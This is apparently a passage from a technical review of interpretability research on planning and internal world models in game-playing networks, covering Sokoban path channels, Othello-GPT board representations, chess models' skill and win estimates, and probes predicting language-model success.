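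The researchers wiped what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, but let the network recompute them from the latest observation. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels than others, the researchers also wiped a random 37 of the path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%. Long-term planning therefore depends mostly on the path channels, although the others matter too.

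The researchers then changed the activations to make the agent take a different action. This worked 86.3% of the time in the channels for boxes and 53.2% in those for the agent. The lower figure included moments when the agent was pushing a box, and they found that the agent's path channels affect its actions only when it isn't. This finding supports the explanation for the earlier weak results. Changing the channels that encode the next action for the whole board worked most often, at 99.7%, but this is little evidence of planning because those channels pass on a decision the network has already made.

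Because the path channels have a clear meaning, the researchers could also interpret the weights between them. One set of weights starts a path next to a box or a target. Another set extends the path from the box, one square at a time. For example, if the channel for pushing right is active at a box, these weights activate the same channel one square further to the right. A matching set extends the path backwards from the target. The weights into the channels for other directions are weaker, so the path tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

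Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels. When a path runs into an obstacle, the same weights carry these values back along it, erasing its last few steps and allowing another route to form. When two paths conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other. This gives a mechanism for the revised routes that Bush and colleagues saw in the arrows.

The researchers used this account to predict how to make the network solve larger levels. They multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, so that longer paths would remain stable. The agent, which had trained only on 10 × 10 levels including the outer walls, then solved a 40 × 40 level. They also found similar channels and weights in four other trained networks. But the account is still incomplete. It doesn't explain 21 of the 96 channels, and wiping the channels outside the plan also made the agent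 fail some levels.

### Different tests for planning

The studies partly disagree about whether these networks plan because they set different standards.

| Study | Term | What it requires | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues | Look-ahead | The network represents future best moves, and its output depends on them | Present in selected chess puzzles |
| Bush and colleagues | Planning | The agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them | Present in the Sokoban agent |
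| Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) | Causally represented plan | A simple model can read the future actions from the activations, and changing the activations changes those actions to match | Present in the Sokoban agent |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) | Search | The network generates several plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes, and selects the one with the highest value | Probably absent, with low confidence |

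The Sokoban researchers all agree that the agent stores future actions and uses them, but they disagree about whether it evaluates its plans. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to look for a value for each plan and could not find one. They also found that the benefit of giving the agent extra time did not match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. Neither result rules out search, because a linear probe might miss the form in which the network stores a value, and a neural network could search differently from A*.

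The path channels partly meet the definition used by Bush and colleagues, because a path weakens when it leads to an impossible move, which is a simple way of evaluating a plan by its consequences. They have not been shown to meet the stricter definition of search, which requires a forecast of how well a complete plan would turn out. Whether one path suppresses another depends on the relative strengths of their activations, and nobody has shown that these strengths provide such a forecast.

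Less is known about how Lc0's network finds future moves. Jenner and colleagues identified some of the attention heads that carry information about these moves, but did not explain how the network finds the third move. Until that is explained, the network may be using a general method of looking ahead, or it may have learned a large collection of tactical patterns along with their expected follow-up moves.

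Both games also suit this research unusually well because a future move has a definite location on the board, and both networks store much of the relevant information at the matching square. OpenAI Five's hidden state is not organized by location in this way. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a small Pac-Man game and in a Sokoban agent with a different network design, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

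## Models trained on game records: the board and the win percentage inside them

Unlike Lc0's network and the Sokoban agents, which receive the current board as input, a sequence model trained on game records receives only the moves so far and learns to predict the next one. Researchers have still read the board from the activations of such models. They have also changed which moves a model predicts by editing that internal board.

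### Learning the rules from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs change colour, and the player with more discs at the end wins.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on such games. Its vocabulary has 60 "words", one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four centre squares start full). Each word begins as a random list of numbers, so nothing in the input indicates that B4 and C4 are neighbours. After every move the network gives each of the 60 squares a probability, and training minimises

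loss = −ln p(the move actually played)

The larger training set contained 20 million games of random legal moves. These games contain no strategy to copy, so the best possible prediction spreads the probability over the legal moves. Suppose 30 squares are empty and 10 of them are legal moves, all equally likely. Spreading the probability evenly over all 30 squares gives a loss of ln 30 ≈ 3.40, compared with ln 10 ≈ 2.30 for the 10 legal ones. To get the lower loss, the network has to work out which moves are legal, which depends on the colours of discs that may have flipped several times.

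In new games, the network's top move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with one first move, which accounts for a quarter of all possible openings. A second network, trained on about 110,000 championship games, chose an illegal move 5.17% of the time.

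### Whose disc is it?

Li and colleagues trained probes on Othello-GPT's activations to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, misclassifying 20.4% of squares even in the best layer, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7%. A probe with a hidden layer can do some of the computation itself, but these probes still misclassified about 25% of squares on the untrained network, so most of the improvement must come from what Othello-GPT had learned.

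Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe was enough if they used the labels "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", where "mine" is the colour of the player about to move. The best linear probe then classified 99.6% of squares correctly, up from 75% with the old labels.

The old labels failed because the players alternate. Suppose one direction in the activations is positive for discs of the player to move, so that it means "black" on Black's turns and "white" on White's. A linear probe for black discs would need a positive weight on this direction for half the moves and a negative weight for the other half, so the best single weight is near zero. Such a probe can recognise empty squares but has to guess the colours of the discs. Since about half the board is full on average,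 it should get the empty half right and guess half of the rest correctly, for a total of roughly 75%, which is the score it actually got. When a probe fails, the network may therefore still hold the information in a different form from the one the researcher tested for.

### Editing the board inside the network

To find out whether the predictions depend on this board, Li and colleagues changed the colour of one disc in the activations and left the list of moves alone. They adjusted the activations x for the latest move in small steps:

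x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where L is the probe's error measured against the desired board and α is the step size. They repeated this in five successive layers, because after an edit to one layer the next layer could restore the original colour.

The test compares the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N most likely moves. It counts every illegal move in the network's list and every legal move missing from it, so one wrong move counts as two errors. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12, or one wrong move in about 17 positions. It worked equally well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game contained those boards, so this is strong evidence that the network computes its moves from the board in its activations.

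Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction of their probe to the activations in each layer. This reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with 0.02 errors.

The same edits can produce a saliency map over a board that was never part of the input. Li and colleagues changed the represented state of each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of the predicted move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that produced large drops were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares produced large drops too, which is expected if expert moves depend on more of the position.

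The network's internal board doesn't account for every prediction, however. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly with the first layer whose preferred moves were all legal. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. Few squares are empty by then, and many of those are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. Editing the internal board still worked in these positions, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, which suggests that the network combines the board with a simpler rule.

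### A chess model that estimates its players' strength

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tried the same approach on chess games between people. The approach had worked poorly on the Othello network trained on championship games. Karvonen suspected that network's training set was too small, so the new networks were trained on 16 million games from Lichess. They read each game one character at a time, as text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predict the next character.

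The larger network, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It scored 64% against the weakest level of Stockfish 16, which is rated at about 1300. Linear probes correctly classified 99.6% of squares into 13 classes (empty, or one of six types of piece in either colour), compared with 74.7% on an untrained network.

Karvonen then deleted pieces from the internal board. In each of 5,000 positions, he found a piece the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the network's moves were legal on a board lacking the piece, mostly because it still moved the missing piece. With the edit, 92.0% were legal. In one published example, the edit also blurred the network's representation of other pawns, so similar blurring may have caused some of the remaining illegal moves.

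Predicting human games also involves predicting who is playing, because strong and weak players choose different moves. Between turns 25 and 35, a linear probe could tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same probe on an untrained network reached 69.3%. To get a direction for skill, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. He then added this direction to the activations, or subtracted it, while the networks played Stockfish:

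| Network and starting position | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The percentages are scores over 5,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win. Training rewarded these networks for continuing a record plausibly, not for winning, and a record that begins with 20 random moves looks like beginners' play. Karvonen's skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The network could apparently find better moves than it was predicting, and adding the skill direction made it predict some of them.

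Random damage to the activations would be very unlikely to raise a score from 16.7% to 43.2%, so the rise is good evidence that the direction influences the choice of moves. The drops are weaker evidence, because many kinds of damage make a network play worse. The 2.7-point gain in games from the normal start is about three standard errors, and Karvonen reported the best of several settings, so part of the gain may be luck.

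The skill estimate is different from a win estimate, because two strong players can be in a level position or one where White is winning easily, and so can two weak players.

### One board or many local rules?

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that legal moves and accurate probes are too easy a test of a world model. They imagine Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A program that picked columns at random, with no information about the board, would still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

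They propose stricter tests. In the compression test, two different orders of moves lead to the same board, so the network should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the boards differ, and the network should find the continuations that are legal on one but not on the other. They also tried detours, replacing some of the network's moves with other legal moves chosen at random, to see whether the network can finish the game legally. The table combines their results for the two Othello networks with those of Li and colleagues.

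| Test | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| Top move illegal | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Squares misread by the best probe with a hidden layer | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Compression score | 0% | 98% |
| Distinguishing continuations found | 27% | 100% |
| Games finished legally, 1% of moves replaced | 66% | 99% |
| Games finished legally, 10% of moves replaced | 5% | 97% |

The compression score of 0% probably makes the championship network look worse than it is. The test samples 30 continuations, and a pair of move orders fails if a single move in any of them has a probability above 1% after one order but not after the other. If the continuations average 30 moves, that makes 900 checks. If the network's predictions were inconsistent on only 0.5% of the checks, a pair would pass about 0.995⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 1% of the time. It may also be reasonable for a model of human games to predict different moves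 for the same board, because the order of moves can reveal how strong the players are.

The results with detours are harder to explain away. If each move in a 60-move game has a 1% chance of being replaced, about 55% of games (0.99⁶⁰) contain no detour. The 66% success rate therefore implies that the championship network finished only about a quarter of the games with a detour. Its internal board evidently works for ordinary expert games but fails soon after play becomes unusual.

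A second objection is that even the better network may have no general procedure for working out the board. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites evidence that Othello-GPT's board model is fragmented. Such a model might consist of many separate rules, each working out the colour of one square from a few nearby moves. The paper warns that probes can wrongly suggest a fragmented model is sound, and it tests models with move sequences chosen to expose their errors.

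But local rules may be the best that Othello-GPT can do. Nanda and colleagues point out that replaying a game one move at a time would take about 60 layers, and the network has eight. The editing experiments depend only on how the network uses the board, not on how it computes it. If local rules do produce the board, the compression score of 98% shows that they work together very well in the network trained on random games.

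In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) defend the board model without using probes. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and looked for a linear map W that turns one model's activations F₁ into another's F₂, by minimising ‖WF₁ − F₂‖. The activations matched with up to 99% accuracy. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence than the probes. It suggests that the representation isn't specific to one design, but models trained on the same games could also share the same gaps. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates were 2.8% to 6.2% after training on all the random games, and 21.9% to 37.2% after training on all the championship games.

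The simplest explanation for the difference between the two kinds of training is the amount and variety of data. There were more than 100 times as many random games as championship games, and the random games reach positions that experts avoid. Karvonen's results suggest that human games can also be enough if there are millions of them. His chess networks won some games even after 20 random moves had led to positions far from normal play.

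### Win percentages in 128 bins

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a chess network to predict the result of the game, which none of the networks above does. They took the positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move for 50 milliseconds, which produced 15.3 billion examples. The network's input is the current position, written as text, and one candidate move, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the board from a list of moves.

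Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted each score c to a win percentage with a formula from Lichess:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 c))

A lead of one pawn converts to a win percentage of 59%, three pawns to 75% and ten pawns to 97.5%. The network is trained to assign a probability to each of 128 equal bins, each about 0.78 points wide, that cover the range from 0% to 100%. The win estimate for a move is the probability-weighted average of the bins. The program doesn't search, and it plays the move with the highest estimate, as TD-Gammon does.

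The largest network, with 270 million weights, reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 puzzles. Its rating against other programs was only 2299, compared with 2713 for Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move. The network had therefore learned to approximate Stockfish's judgements well, but not perfectly.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a transformer from the Lc0 project, designed for playing strength rather than for copying a search program. In one example, it correctly rates a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can't be dislodged, as a draw. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the Lc0 transformers play better than their own at a similar size.

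### When every move rates 99%

The top bin starts at 127/128 ≈ 99.2%, which corresponds to a lead of about 13 pawns. Any larger lead falls into the same bin. So does every forced checkmate, because Ruoss and colleagues labelled them all 100%, regardless of length. In one game, a smaller version of the network could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a line that takes five. Both moves had the same label in training, so only small errors in the network's outputs could rank one above the other.

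One slow win does no harm, but the network has no record of its earlier choices and may switch to another plan on the next move. Suppose White has two winning plans. Each takes five moves in a row, and switching to the other plan undoes all the progress. If the estimates are practically equal, each choice is like a coin toss, and the expected number of moves until five in a row follow the same plan is

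2⁵ − 1 = 31

Suppose that every move carries a 1% risk of a mistake that throws away the win. A player who sticks to one plan then fails 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5% of the time, and a player who tosses a coin fails about 24% of the time. An estimate of 99.6% would be far too high for the program that produced it, even if Stockfish would nearly always win from the same position.

Here the forecasts accurately estimate Stockfish's percentages but no longer rank the winning moves. AlphaGo's training also treated all wins as equal, and it gave up points when ahead as a result. Tesauro's backgammon networks, by contrast, made inaccurate forecasts that usually ranked the moves correctly.

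Finer bins would not separate the two checkmates, because both have the same label. Discounting slower wins would separate them, but the output would then no longer be a plain win percentage. If each move multiplied the value of a win by 0.99, checkmate in three would be worth 0.970 and checkmate in five 0.951, which are more than two bins apart.

When the network rated its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish agreed, Ruoss and colleagues instead had the program play whichever of the five Stockfish preferred. The Lichess ratings therefore include some help from search, but only in positions that were already won. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that indecision may still explain part of the gap between the two ratings, because people often resign lost positions and programs don't.

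### A language model's own expectation of success

Ruoss and colleagues' network outputs a win percentage because its training data included win percentages. A general language model has no such output, but its activations could still contain information about whether it will succeed. Little published work appears to look for this in games, and the closest studies from 2025 and 2026 measure something else.

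*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) trains probes on language models playing a variant of Kuhn poker (a very small poker game), a word game called The Chameleon, and repeated games in which both players choose at once. The poker probes predict facts such as the opponent's strategy or hidden card, not the model's own chance of winning. They used 2,000 separate trials, with 65% for fitting, 15% for choosing settings and 20% for testing.

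*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) asks language models in words about the chance of winning. A typical prompt describes a game of three in a row on a 3 × 5 board and asks how likely the first player is to win, on a scale from 0 to 100, if both sides play reasonably. The answer is a stated estimate for the game in general, and it may differ from anything a probe would find in the activations during play.

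Outside games, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) comes closer. It trains probes to predict whether a language model's answer will be right, using the model's activations from before it starts the answer. In one test on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort, the area under the ROC curve, also used to score the Capture the Flag probes, was 0.64 for a linear probe and 0.76 for a probe with a hidden layer. The study suggests that longer reasoning may leave the information in a form that a linear probe can't read, though the more complex probe did worse than the linear one at predicting success rates.

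These scores are well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but they don't show that the model has an expectation about itself. The study's probes could also predict how difficult people find a question, and any model is more likely to get a hard question wrong. In a game, a probe could predict the winner from which side has more pieces. A better test would use positions that a chess engine rates as equal and check whether the probe could still predict which ones this particular model would lose.
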